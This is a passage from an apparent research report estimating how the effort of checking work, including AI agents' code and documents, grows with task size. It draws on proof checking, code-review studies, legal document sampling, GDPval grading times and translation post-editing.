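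Mathematicians have used this approach on a very large scale. Babai and colleagues described the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 15,000 pages in which members of a large team each proved some of the lemmas (intermediate results), and doubted that any one person had been able to check all of it. A lemma states exactly what the rest of the proof can rely on, so a reader can check its proof without checking the others. In other kinds of work, the connections between parts are often less explicit. One chapter of a market report may assume that prices will fall while another assumes they will rise, and two people who each check one chapter will both miss the contradiction.

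### Why checking could grow more slowly than the task

A reviewer can sometimes check a general rule instead of every case. If an agent changes the date format in a thousand places in a program, the reviewer can check the new format once and search for any remaining uses of the old one. Liang accepts that tasks with this kind of hierarchy, where one high-level decision settles many smaller ones, could have an exponent below 1. But Liang's argument is about giving instructions, and it applies to checking only if the reviewer can tell that the agent followed the rule everywhere.

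The user could go further and judge only the final result. Liang gives the example of handing an agent $10,000 and asking for an app that brings in $100,000 a year. The instruction is short and the revenue is easy to check, however much work the agent does. But the user may also want the app to be clearly legal and not to collapse after six months. Each such condition adds to the checking, and the user may not think of it until an agent has violated it.

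Some estimates assume a low exponent. *agent economics a botec on feasibility*, a rough calculation of when agents are worth using, sets the cost of review at 15 percent of the human hourly rate and caps it at four hours. Beyond the cap, longer tasks cost no more to check. This is plausible if a test suite does nearly all the checking, but not if a person must read a month's worth of output.

Machine checks are the best case for an exponent well below 1. A proof checker can check a proof a thousand times longer without taking more of a person's time, but people still have to check the specification. *EconCSLib* (2026) describes an AI-assisted library of results in economics and computation, written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Someone has to confirm that each formal statement matches the one in the original paper and that the library defines terms such as "convexity" correctly.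 Most of the library's intended users do not know enough Lean to do this.

The remaining human effort depends on the length of the statements and definitions, not of the proofs. The exponent could be close to zero for one theorem with a very long proof, and close to 1 for a long project of many separate theorems.

Machine checks that cover only part of the work may not change the exponent. If tests do four fifths of the checking at every task length, the review share falls from 20 percent to 4 percent, but the exponent stays the same. The exponent falls only if tests do a larger fraction of the checking as tasks get longer.

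### Checking a proof without reading it

In the early 1990s, computer scientists proved the PCP ("probabilistically checkable proofs") theorem, which shows that a suitably rewritten proof can be checked by reading a small, fixed number of places in it. Arora, in *How NP Got a New Definition*, gives the example of an imaginary proof of the Riemann hypothesis that is several thousand pages long and would take mathematicians years to check. A computer could rewrite the proof so that a checker needs to read only a few hundred randomly chosen bits, a number that does not increase with the proof's length. A correct proof always passes, and an incorrect one has a negligible chance of passing.

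Spot checks don't work on ordinary proofs because a single hidden error is enough to make a proof worthless. *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs*, a review article, gives the familiar "proofs" that 1 = 2 as an example. If a 10,000-line proof has one wrong line, someone who reads 100 random lines has a 1 percent chance of finding it.

The rewritten proof uses an error-correcting code, a way of writing messages so that any two of them differ in a large fraction of places. A false proof therefore either breaks the rules of the code in many places, or follows them and fails tests of its content in many places.

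Arora describes a simple test of this kind. Suppose a huge table is supposed to list the values of a linear function, which here means that the value for the sum of two inputs is the sum of their values. The checker picks two inputs at random and looks up whether their values add up to the value for their sum. If the table differs from every linear function in at least 20 percent of its entries, it fails this test at least 10 percent of the time. A few dozen repetitions will almost certainly expose the problem, whatever the size of the table.

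For complete proofs, the review article describes a test that reads three bits and catches a false proof almost half the time. Repeating the test 100 times would mean reading 300 bits, and the probability of missing a false proof would be roughly one in 2^100.

The theorem shows that checking effort does not have to grow in proportion to the work, but most work cannot be put into the required form. Arora notes that the proof has to be written in a formal system, because computers could not check one written in English. For computations, according to *Verifying Computations Without Reexecuting Them*, the claim has to be that a particular program gives a particular output on a particular input. Such a check could in principle establish that a company had run a certain AI model on a user's request, but not that the market report the model wrote was any good.

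Specification also remains a problem. Babai and colleagues imagined one reliable PC monitoring a "herd of supercomputers" running untrustworthy software, but the statement being proved has to be encoded too. Otherwise, the proof could establish a slightly different theorem and the checker would not detect the difference.

Early versions were also impractical because they would have taken thousands of years to produce and check a proof. Researchers later made them vastly faster, but this saves computing time more than human time, because a person with a formal proof can already give it to an ordinary proof checker, which reads every line. For a building design or a business plan, nobody has an encoding that would spread each error across the whole document. Reviewers can still sample parts of the document, but sampling reliably finds only fairly common errors.

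### When automating gets cheaper faster than verifying

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make an economic argument that checking will hold AI back. In their model, it pays to automate a task when the cost of doing so is below the human wage. People can afford to verify the output when that cost is within a budget that reflects what is at stake. The cost of automating falls as computing power and knowledge accumulate, while verifying depends on people:

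cost of verifying = wage × feedback delay / experience

The feedback delay is the time it takes to find out whether an output was right, which could be milliseconds for a program error or years for an investment. As computing power grows, agents can do almost every task cheaply, but the range of tasks that people can afford to verify does not grow with it. This gives firms a reason to use unverified AI output. Automation also widens the gap between what agents can do and what people can verify, because it removes the junior jobs in which people gain the experience they need to verify work.

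The formula contains no term for task length, so an investment analysis that takes an hour and one that takes a month cost the same to verify if both take five years to prove right or wrong. Catalini and colleagues explain that their cost includes the time a reviewer is responsible for the outcome, as well as the time spent checking. This is a reasonable way to think about risk, but it doesn't show whether the review exponent is above or below 1. Their main claim doesn't require a high exponent either, because at a review share of 20 percent checking already costs far more than running the AI.

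Human verification is also scarce in the model partly by definition. Once a machine can do a check, such as running a test, Catalini and colleagues count it as execution instead of verification. But a firm still saves time when tests replace most of its manual review. Catalini and colleagues do let better monitoring shorten the feedback delay, and they recommend cryptographic records of how an output was made. These records can show which model and data produced the output, but not whether it is correct.

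Catalini and colleagues are pessimistic largely because they doubt that AI can reliably check AI. In their model, using AI as a checker makes the measured cost of verification fall as computing power grows, which could close the gap. They call this improvement an illusion because the AI doing the work and the AI checking it may have the same blind spots. They represent this problem with a penalty that they assume, rather than estimate, to be much greater than 1.

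The argument about junior jobs also has a weakness, because it depends on how the model treats pay. In the main model, wages are fixed and experience makes verification cheaper, so a loss of experience makes it more expensive. In an extension, expert pay rises faster than expertise, so verification by more experienced people costs more and a loss of experience would make it cheaper. The argument therefore needs another reason for costs to rise, such as higher pay for the few experts who remain.

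*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) reaches a more mixed conclusion about skills. In its model, an organisation with better routine checks builds less human checking skill, so it may catch fewer errors if those checks are disrupted. But the organisation's expected costs fall overall, so letting some skill decline can be a sensible choice.

*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) assumes that machine checking can grow with the volume of AI output and that only the checking people must do is limited. If machines can handle 20 percent of the checking and people have time for half of the rest, 60 percent gets done. More output lowers that percentage when people have no time to check more, but a larger machine share raises it. Whether checking falls behind therefore depends on how much of each kind of work machines can check and how quickly people can check the rest.

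## Code review: measured effort against the size of the change

Software teams have kept records of code reviews since the 1970s, so there is more data on checking code than on checking most other kinds of work. The records relate reviewing time to the number of lines, not to how long the code took to write, so they are evidence about s, the power that links checking time to the size of the output, and only indirectly about the review exponent b.

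### Reading rates and the 400-line rule

Formal code inspection goes back to Michael Fagan, who published his work at IBM in 1976. According to *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*, a book from the software company Smart Bear, Fagan tried many variations and settled on a procedure for reviewing up to 250 lines at a time.

Later guidance also covered speed, and one common recommendation is to read no more than 200 lines an hour. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) tested this limit on two sets of programs, one of 371 and the other of 246. The programs came from the Personal Software Process, a training method in which developers review their own work and record their time and defects. Review speed significantly affected the share of defects removed, even after Kemerer and Paulk allowed for differences in developers' ability. At 200 lines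 an hour or less, developers found more than half of the defects in their code and nearly two thirds of those in their designs.

*An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality* (Paulk, 2005), an earlier analysis of the same kind of data, gives a rough idea of how much extra review time helps. It fitted a regression to 1,758 C programs. Each extra hour of review per 1,000 lines was associated with about 1.5 fewer defects per 1,000 lines in later testing, where the average was about 32. Slowing from 400 lines an hour to 200 adds 2.5 hours per 1,000 lines, which corresponds to about four fewer defects, or 12 percent of the average. This may understate the benefit, because the regression also controls for the number of defects found in the review, and finding defects is the main way a review improves the code.

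The best-known advice about review size comes from a study at Cisco that ended in 2006. For ten months, 50 developers reviewed every change to MeetingPlace, a conferencing product, for a total of 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines. Smart Bear analysed the data and had a commercial interest in the results, because the developers used its reviewing tool, which recorded their hours automatically. In an article on CMCrossroads, Smart Bear advised teams to review at most 200 to 400 lines at once, read no faster than 500 lines an hour and stop after 60 to 90 minutes. The reviews in the study averaged about 1,280 lines, more than three times the upper limit.

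Smart Bear based the size limit on the number of defects found per 1,000 lines, which fell sharply once a change had more than 200 lines. The evidence is weaker than the firm advice suggests, partly because the study had no control group. The tool's defect records were also unreliable, so the researchers read the discussions in 300 randomly chosen reviews and counted the defects themselves, according to mikeconley.ca's *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*. They counted as a defect any change to the code that would not have happened without the review. On average they found 32 defects per 1,000 lines, but 61 percent of the reviews had none.

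Some of the Cisco findings are also hard to reconcile. Reviewers found about 15 defects an hour whatever the size of the change. If they also found fewer defects per line in large changes, they must have spent less time on each line. Yet the researchers saw no clear link between the size of a change and reading speed. Differences between reviewers may have hidden a link, since several people who reviewed the same code took very different amounts of time.

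Google's engineers mostly avoid large reviews. Continuous Delivery 2.0's *How Google’s Code Review Frequency Changes With Engineer Experience* summarises a 2018 case study in which reviewers made about five comments per 100 lines and two comments per change. If both figures are simple averages, the average change had about 40 lines. Newly hired engineers received about eight comments per 100 lines, compared with 4.5 for those with three years at the company.

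Small changes are easier to review, but a large job becomes many small changes. If each 40-line change takes the same time to review, a job with ten times as much code takes ten times as long to review, so s is 1.

### Time spent and time needed

The most useful data on how reviewing time grows with size come from a Lucent site in Nuremberg that developed optical networking equipment. Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues (1999), in *Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting*, analysed 340 reviews there, 101 of code and the rest of specifications and designs. Projects at the site usually spent 12 to 18 percent of their total effort on reviews. This equals 14 to 22 percent of the effort spent on everything else, so 20 percent is a realistic figure for work written by people.

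Laitenberger and colleagues related the logarithm of preparation time (the time reviewers spent looking for defects before they met) to the logarithm of size. For code, size explained only about 8 percent of the variation in preparation time. Their coefficient, 0.287, is in standard deviations, but the spread of the data allows a rough conversion to an exponent. If the middle half of the reviews took two to eight hours of preparation and a quarter of the code components had more than 3,420 lines, the exponent is about 0.23. Reviewers would then spend about 17 percent longer on a component with twice as many lines.

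This estimate may be too low because some of the reviews covered existing components that developers had modified. If reviewers read only the modified parts, the size of the whole component would be a poor measure of how much they read, which would weaken the measured relationship between size and effort.

Reviewers probably found a smaller share of the defects in large components than in small ones, so an exponent near 0.23 does not show that long tasks take remarkably little effort to check. Preparation time predicted the number of defects found much better than size did, and the direct effect of size was not statistically significant for code. Laitenberger and colleagues suspected that reviewers got tired.

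The reviewers also read quickly. The median code component had 1,450 lines, and the median review took eight person-hours, usually with three reviewers. Even if they had spent all of that time reading and none in the meeting, each would have had to read more than 540 lines an hour. At 200 lines an hour, three reviewers would have needed about 22 person-hours.

An example shows how far the time people spend on review can differ from the time they need. Suppose that reading code at 200 lines an hour catches half of the defects, and that each further reading at that speed catches half of the rest. By the same rule, reading at 400 lines an hour catches 29 percent. Suppose also that the code contains 20 defects per 1,000 lines.

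A reviewer spends one hour on a 200-line change and finds two of its four defects. The next change has 800 lines and 16 defects. The time it takes depends on what the reviewer is trying to achieve:

| Aim for the 800-line change | Hours | Defects found | Defects missed | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish in two hours | 2 | 4.7 | 11.3 | 0.5 |
| Find half of the defects, as before | 4 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
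| Miss only two defects, as before | 12 | 14 | 2 | 1.8 |

A firm that recorded only hours would see a change four times as large take twice as long to review, and might conclude that large changes take relatively little time to check for their size. Counting defects found per hour would not reveal the missed defects, because the hurried reviewer finds 2.3 an hour in the large change, slightly more than the two an hour in the small one. The steady rate of 15 defects an hour at Cisco is therefore compatible with reviewers missing a larger share of the defects in large changes.

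Finding a constant share of defects is enough when each missed defect does about the same harm, because total harm then grows in proportion to the work. If a single defect could ruin the whole job, the reviewer has to keep the number of missed defects constant, which takes much longer. The exponent falls as changes get larger. Going from 800 lines to 3,200 would raise the time from 12 hours to 80, an exponent of about 1.4.

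Repeated readings probably find fewer defects than the example suggests. Laitenberger and colleagues point out that the defects found late in a review tend to be harder to find, so a second reading may well catch less than half of what the first missed.

### Do reviewers miss more in large changes?

When reviewers find fewer defects per line in a large change, the change may contain fewer defects per line. A 2,000-line change often contains long stretches of routine code. Laitenberger and colleagues cite earlier studies in which larger pieces of software had proportionally fewer defects. In Paulk's regression, each additional 100 lines of program was also associated with 5.6 fewer testing defects per 1,000 lines, after controlling for review speed and other factors.

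Measuring defects per line can also mislead. One defect in a 20-line change is 50 per 1,000 lines, while one in a 500-line change is two per 1,000. If reviewers tended to report one or two defects per change regardless of its size, the number per line would fall steeply with size even if they reviewed small and large changes equally well.

In about 15 percent of the reviews in the Cisco study, the author had added notes explaining the change to the reviewer, and reviewers found hardly any defects in these changes. This low defect count also has two opposite explanations. Authors may have noticed and fixed their own mistakes while writing the notes. Or the notes may have made reviewers less critical, so they checked whether the code did what the author described but not whether it was a good idea. Smart Bear read 300 of these reviews and favoured the first explanation, because reviewers often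 argued with the notes or commented on other parts of the code. The commentary on mikeconley.ca leans towards the second. The question matters for agents because they can attach a fluent explanation to every change.

To measure how much reviewers miss, researchers need to know how many defects each change contained. They could plant defects in changes of different sizes, or follow the code to see what breaks later. The Cisco researchers did neither, so their data cannot distinguish careless reading from cleaner code. Kemerer and Paulk come closer, because they compared the defects found in review with those found later. But they studied review speed rather than the size of the change, and the developers in their data were reviewing their own code.

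### Changes written by agents

Most of these studies predate AI coding agents, but agents' code may not be very different from people's. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people, all in popular Python projects. Most differences were small, and the agents' changes were about as likely as people's to introduce bugs, or less likely. The older reading rates are therefore a reasonable starting point for agent-written code. However, the comparison covers only accepted changes, and reviewers also spend time on rejected ones.

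The largest study of how much attention agents' changes receive is by Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*. They tried to predict which of 33,707 pull requests from 2,807 projects would take the most effort to review, using only what is known when the agent submits the change, such as the number of lines and the types of files. They defined effort as the number of reviews and comments and called the top 20 percent "high cost".

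The size of a pull request was the strongest predictor of effort, with a correlation of about 0.6. Dao and colleagues scored each model by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen high-effort pull request above a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing would score 0.5. Their full model scored 0.96 on later pull requests, and size alone scored 0.93. Maintainers who looked only at the 20 percent of pull requests that the full model ranked highest would see 69 percent of the high-effort ones.

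Large changes were far more likely to take a lot of effort to review. Within each size group, Dao and colleagues used size to pick out the fifth of changes most likely to do so. Only about 1 percent of these picks were correct among changes of fewer than 51 lines, compared with 33 percent among changes of 124 to 324 lines.

But the link between size and effort partly reflects differences between projects. When Dao and colleagues tested their models on projects that were not in the training data, the score for size alone dropped from 0.93 to 0.65, while the full model still scored 0.83. Some projects may receive larger changes and also have more discussion of every change, which would make size look more important than it is within a single project.

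The number of comments is also a poor measure of reviewing time. A maintainer who spends a day reading 2,000 lines and approves them without comment adds one review to the count, while one who spends ten minutes disputing a function's name may add six comments. The correlation of 0.6 therefore cannot be converted into an exponent for reviewing time.

The data do show that recorded time can be misleading. Maintainers merged 28 percent of the pull requests within a minute. The median one changed 68 lines, so reading it in that minute would require a speed of more than 4,000 lines an hour. According to Smart Bear's article, a reviewer going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all. Some developers may have read the code in the agent's own interface before opening the pull request, and the public record would not include that time. Others may have relied on tests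 or accepted the change unread.

### The code around the change

Reviewers also have to know the project's existing code. An agent may write a function that duplicates one already in the project, and the reviewer can't tell this from the change alone. If larger projects require much more of this knowledge, long agent projects could become harder to review as they grow.

In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) measured how often reviewers of agents' pull requests mention existing functions, files or other items outside the change. Farrag used a program to detect these mentions in 92,042 review comments from 2,034 projects. In one case, an agent had edited some documentation, and the reviewer suggested giving more prominence to a different function already defined in another file.

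About 6.5 percent of comments referred to something outside the change. The odds were 1.35 times as high in a project with ten times as many code files (95 percent interval 1.15 to 1.59). Farrag estimated the rate of accidental matches between words in comments and names in the project, and found that they did not explain the increase, even though larger projects contain more names to match. Most of the increase seemed to occur between small projects and those with up to about 3,000 code files. People's pull requests showed a similar pattern.

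The effect is small. A tenfold increase in the number of files would raise the share from 6.5 to 8.6 percent, since the odds grow as the number of files to the power of 0.13. The true share is probably higher because the program misses many references. A reviewer may also spend an hour studying the surrounding code without mentioning it. Still, there is no sign in these comments that the work of checking a change against the rest of the project grows as fast as the project does.

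Farrag summarizes earlier research suggesting two other ways that size could make review less efficient. Bosu and colleagues (2015) found that a smaller share of review comments was useful when a change touched more files. Ehsani and colleagues (2026) found that maintainers were less likely to merge larger changes from agents. If larger changes are rejected more often, reviewing time grows faster per accepted change than per change reviewed. For example, if a change four times as large takes four times as long to review but is half as likely to be accepted, each accepted change takes eight times as much reviewing time, an exponent of 1.5.

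### How much larger changes have become

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average change that people merged at Meta had 105.9 percent more significant lines than a year before. Developers also submitted 51 percent more changes each month, and AI agents accounted for more than 80 percent of that growth. If both figures describe the same changes, each developer now produces about 3.1 times as much code for colleagues to review.

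How much reviewing this requires depends on the exponent s. Total reviewing time would rise by a factor of 1.8 with the exponent of 0.23 estimated from the Lucent data, by 3.1 if reviewers caught the same share of defects, and by 5.5 if they missed no more defects per change than before. Meta's reviewers have not kept up, since they now review a smaller share of changes within 24 hours. Adams and colleagues do not report how long reviewers spend on changes of different sizes, so their data cannot show which exponent applies.

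Another team at the company considers line-by-line review incompatible with AI-written code at this scale (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026, *From Code Review to Code Critique*). The team has built a tool that picks out the parts of a change that most need human attention.

Other companies' figures vary widely. DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' productivity, found that AI had increased the median pull request by 64 percent. Jellyfish, another vendor, compared weekly data from many companies and estimated that going from no AI use to full use raises the average number of added lines from 74.8 to 88.4, an increase of 18 percent. *We 3.5x'd Our Pull Requests with AI*, an account from one software firm, reports that the average pull request grew from 232 lines to 817, twice the Cisco study's upper limit. The median grew from 66 to 210, and reviewers caught fewer bugs.

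Larger changes could mean that developers are giving agents longer tasks, or that agents write more code than people do for the same task. In the second case, reviewing takes more time even though the tasks haven't grown. None of the four companies' figures distinguish between these explanations.

### Which exponent fits

The best estimate of s for the time reviewers actually spend is the 0.23 from Lucent, which is rough. Using it to project the time needed to check long tasks would assume that people will accept worse reviews as the work grows.

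An exponent of s = 1 is the most reasonable assumption if the goal is to find a constant share of defects. Kemerer and Paulk's results imply it if reading at 200 lines an hour works equally well for large and small changes, because ten times as many lines then take ten times as long. None of these studies tested that condition directly. Fatigue doesn't justify a higher exponent if reviewers can take breaks or share the work, although reviewers need some time to get oriented whenever they start or resume. Exponents of 1.4 to 1.8 are plausible when the number of missed defects has to stay constant, but they come from the worked example, not from measurements.

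These values apply to lines of code. Dividing the number of lines a task produces per hour of skilled human time by the number a reviewer reads per hour gives an estimate of the review share. If a reviewer reads 200 lines an hour and the task produces 40 lines per hour of skilled human time, the review share is 20 percent. If an agent writes twice as much code for the same task, the share is 40 percent. As long as the number of lines per hour of task length stays constant, the review exponent b equals s, which is 1. Debugging often doesn't meet that condition.

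The Lucent data extend further than most, but even there most code components had fewer than 3,420 lines, which would take about 17 hours to read at 200 lines an hour. A task that would take a person a month could easily produce more code than that, so an exponent of 1 is an extrapolation at that scale.

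## Document review: full reading, sampling and missed errors

Lawyers and auditors have long had to check collections of documents too large for one person to read. In American lawsuits, each side can require the other to hand over documents relevant to the dispute, a process called discovery. Traditionally, lawyers read every email and file to decide which ones to hand over. Researchers have measured how long this reading takes and how much readers miss. The task is easier than checking a report for errors, because the reader only has to recognise whether a document is about the right subject.

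### Reading everything

Some of the best data come from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of experiments sponsored by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its Legal Track tested ways of finding relevant documents. *Overview of the TREC 2008 Legal Track*, by Oard, Hedin and colleagues, reports that the volunteers who judged the documents, mostly law students, averaged 25 an hour in 2006, 20 in 2007 and 21.5 in 2008, or 2.4 to 3 minutes per document. At a steady speed, the total time grows in proportion to the number of documents, as it does for code. These rates are of little use for estimating how long it takes to review long documents, because the volunteers could set aside anything over 300 pages.

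Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010), in *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery*, studied a much larger review. The US Department of Justice had asked for documents about the telephone company Verizon's purchase of its competitor MCI. Verizon had 225 lawyers review 1.6 million items, which took about four months and cost $13.6 million, or $8.50 per item. About two years later, two teams of five experienced reviewers independently reread a random sample of 5,000 documents. One team agreed with the original decisions on 76 percent of documents and the other on 72 percent. The two teams agreed with each other on 70 percent.

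Even these figures make the reviewers look more consistent than they were. The original lawyers had marked fewer than 10 percent of the sample relevant, so someone who marked nothing relevant would have agreed with them more than 90 percent of the time. Of the 488 documents the original lawyers considered relevant, one team picked out 49 percent and the other 54 percent.

Some of the mistakes may have been in the original review, so Oot, a senior lawyer at Verizon, settled the 1,487 disagreements between the two teams. Judged by those decisions, the teams had found 77 and 84 percent of the relevant documents. This method favours the teams because it counts everything they agreed on as correct.

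Roitblat and colleagues also tested two commercial computer systems, which found 46 and 53 percent of the documents that the original lawyers considered relevant. The two teams found about as many but raised more false alarms. However, one system had learned partly from the teams' decisions.

### Reading 2 percent of the documents

*Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) compares full reading with a process in which software chooses what people read. It draws on results from TREC's 2009 experiment, which used about 836,000 emails and attachments from Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. Lawyers wrote mock requests for documents, such as all those about destroying evidence.

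Two teams, one from the University of Waterloo and one from the legal search firm H5, handled five of these requests between them. Waterloo's software learned from each human decision and ranked the unread documents by how likely they were to be relevant. On average, the teams read 1.9 percent of the collection per request.

Nobody read the whole collection. Instead, TREC's reviewers judged a sample of about 7,000 documents for each request, and Grossman and Cormack estimated how they would have done on the rest:

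| Method | Relevant documents found | Selected documents that were relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Software-assisted review | 76.7% | 84.7% |
| Full reading (estimated) | 59.3% | 31.7% |

The difference in the share of relevant documents found was not statistically significant, but the software-assisted teams selected far fewer irrelevant ones. Waterloo spent about 30 hours on each request. At 21.5 documents an hour, reading the whole collection would have taken about 39,000 hours.

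Grossman and Cormack also examined 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had missed on two of the requests. They judged that 65 percent of the misses were plain mistakes, 31 percent came from misinterpreting the request, and 4 percent were debatable. In one email, an Enron employee mentioned shredding until 11 a.m., and the reviewer marked the email as irrelevant to the request about destroying evidence. Such mistakes suggest that inattention was a bigger problem than lack of expertise.

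The study shows that software-assisted review can match or beat full reading, but not that it usually does. Grossman and Cormack picked two of the eleven teams, Waterloo and H5, because they expected them to do well. Cormack had worked on Waterloo's entry. Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues record in *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track* that Grossman was the senior lawyer with the final say on relevance for H5's request. Also, the reviewers' decisions were corrected in the answer key only where a participating team had appealed.

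TREC's scoring method checks work by sampling. The samples averaged about 7,000 documents per request, which would take roughly 330 hours to read at the 2008 rate. That is less than 1 percent of the time needed to read everything.

But a sample cannot find most of what a search has missed. For H5's request, Hedin and colleagues sampled about one in 200 of the messages that no team had selected. Each relevant message in the sample therefore represented about 200 relevant messages in the collection, and nearly all of those remained unidentified.

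### Why the sample does not have to grow

If a share f of the items in a large collection is faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen items include at least one faulty item is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5 percent of items are faulty, a random sample of 59 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one faulty item. The size of the collection barely changes this chance, which is 95.6 percent for 1,000 items and 95.2 percent for a million. If the items are similar in length, checking the sample takes about the same time in both cases, so the review exponent is close to zero.

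The sample does have to grow to detect rarer faults. Detecting a fault rate of 1 percent with the same confidence takes 299 items, and a rate of 0.1 percent takes 2,995.

Financial auditors rely on sampling for much of their work. They must judge whether a company's accounts contain misstatements large enough to matter to the people who use them, and auditing standards don't require them to test every transaction. They often examine the largest transactions individually and sample the rest.

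In a common method called monetary unit sampling, every dollar has the same chance of selection, so an auditor is 100 times as likely to pick a $100,000 invoice as a $1,000 one. If about 60 sampled items contain no errors, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that overstatements come to no more than 5 percent of the total. The same sample size is enough whether the total is $10 million or $10 billion, but 5 percent is $500,000 in the first case and $500 million in the second.

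Sampling can also be used to check human reviewers' work. Barnett and Godjevac, consultants at the software company Autonomy, recommended statistical quality control for legal review because review teams agreed so little.

### When one fault is enough

Sampling works poorly when a single fault can ruin the whole job. If exactly one item in a collection is faulty, someone who reads half of the items has a 50 percent chance of finding it. A 95 percent chance requires reading 95 percent of the items. For large collections, the share to read depends on the number of faults:

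| Faults in the collection | Share to read for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |

If the user can tolerate only a fixed number of faults, a collection ten times as large takes about ten times as long to check, so the review exponent is 1. Sampling keeps checking time constant only if the user can tolerate more faults as the collection grows. At a 5 percent fault rate, a collection of 1,000 items contains 50 faults, and a collection of a million contains 50,000.

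These calculations assume that reviewers recognise every fault they read. If they recognise only 60 percent, close to the share of relevant documents that TREC's reviewers found, a reviewer must read about 100 items instead of 59 when 5 percent of items are faulty. But if there is only a single fault, a reviewer who reads everything still has only a 60 percent chance of finding it. Four people would each have to read the whole collection to raise that chance above 95 percent, assuming they don't tend to overlook the same things.

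### Which AI tasks suit sampling

Sampling suits AI work made up of many similar, independent items, such as sorting a million customer emails by subject, extracting payment dates from 50,000 invoices or writing descriptions for every product in a shop. A reviewer can judge each item without reading the others, and a few wrong items do limited damage. If the agent makes the same mistake repeatedly, such as reading American dates as European ones, a modest sample will probably reveal it.

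Sampling works only if the reviewer chooses items at random, rather than checking only examples the agent offers, and if faults are visible within a single item. If an agent enters one invoice twice in a list of 100,000, both entries look correct, and a sample of 59 will almost never contain both.

A reviewer has to read nearly all of a contract, an engineering design or a chain of legal argument, because one fault can be decisive. A 100-page contract may have 99 sound pages and one clause that lets the other party leave without paying. A bridge design can fail because of one wrong load calculation. The reviewer may also have to compare parts that are far apart.

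Many jobs contain both kinds of work. For example, an agent's report on whether to buy a company might cite 400 documents and base its recommendation on three forecasts. The reviewer could check the forecasts in full and sample the citations, much as an auditor examines the largest transactions. But the reviewer has to understand the argument to know which parts are decisive, and a citation that looks minor may support one of the forecasts.

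Sampling is least useful for the long tasks that time horizons describe, because the steps in those tasks typically depend on each other. It could make a very large batch of short tasks quick to check, but an agent doesn't need a long time horizon to do short tasks.

### How long experts take to check office work

Professional documents take much longer to judge than emails. In OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, experts took 109 minutes on average to grade a task for the first time, almost 40 times as long as TREC's volunteers spent on a document. Monitoring software recorded the experts' times.

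The 27 percent review share based on this figure is uncertain because it relies on professionals' own reports of how long the tasks take. Patwardhan and colleagues also give two averages for the same 220 tasks, 404 minutes and 9.5 hours, and the longer one would reduce the review share to 19 percent.

Even with nearly two hours per review, experts agreed with each other only 71 percent of the time about how the outputs compared. Part of the disagreement is probably about taste, since the experts also considered style and formatting, but a user can't assume one expert's approval settles whether a document is good.

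Sampling can help a firm that receives many such documents decide whether to trust the agent in general. Experts rated about 3 percent of GPT-5's losing outputs, or at most about 2 percent of all its outputs, as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. At a rate of 2 percent, the firm would have to review 149 random documents to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one catastrophic one. This would take about 270 hours at the average GDPval review time, whether the firm received 1,000 documents or 100,000. Catastrophic documents outside the sample would still go undetected.

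The GDPval results do not show how review time changes with task length, because Patwardhan and colleagues report only an average review time. The 220 tasks range from half an hour to 100 hours, with a median of five hours. Experts could have spent about two hours on every document, or minutes on the shortest and days on the longest, and produced the same average. The paper does report how performance changes with length: AI models did best on tasks of up to two hours and steadily worse on longer ones.

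*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses more recent records of how long experts took on the same tasks with and without AI. The time with AI is a single total that covers writing instructions, waiting for the output, reviewing it and correcting it. This is the right total for judging whether AI saves labour, but it cannot be used to calculate what share of that time went to review.

In *Time-Limits and Summaries for Faster Relevance Assessing* (2019), 60 people judged the relevance of either full documents or short summaries, with a limit of 15, 30 or 60 seconds for each. But deciding in a minute whether a document is on topic is very different from deciding whether a long report is correct.

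None of these studies measured how long experts took to find the errors in AI-written reports of different lengths, so they give no measured review exponent for reports, contracts or other long documents. An exponent of 1 remains an assumption.

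## Machine translation: what correcting imperfect output costs

Translators were paid to correct machine output long before AI systems could write useful code or reports. This work, called post-editing, began to replace translation from scratch in the 2000s and became standard for many kinds of text in the 2010s, according to Machine Translate's *Post-editing (human translation)*. Researchers have recorded how long post-editors spend on each sentence and when they type or pause, so translation offers some of the best measurements of how much effort it takes to make unreliable AI output usable.

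A post-editor sees the original text beside the machine's translation, usually one sentence at a time, and fixes the errors. Light post-editing is meant only to give readers the gist. In full post-editing, the goal is a translation good enough to publish, and some firms then have a second linguist revise it, as they would a human translation.

Post-editing time includes both checking and repairs, so it is longer than checking time alone. It is still the right figure for judging whether machine translation saves labour.

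### Time, keystrokes and mental effort

Researchers usually divide post-editing effort into the three kinds Hans Krings distinguished in 2001. Temporal effort is the time the editor spends. Technical effort is the editing itself, which researchers measure by logging keystrokes or comparing the text before and after, as *Time Is Effort* (2025) describes. Cognitive effort is the thinking involved, which researchers can't measure directly and so infer from signs such as pauses.

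A common measure of technical effort is the human-targeted translation edit rate, or HTER:

HTER = number of edits / number of words

An edit inserts, deletes, replaces or moves words. In one example from *DivEMT* (Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues, 2022), the translator replaced only the last word of a 12-word Dutch sentence. One edit in 12 words is an HTER of about 8 percent.

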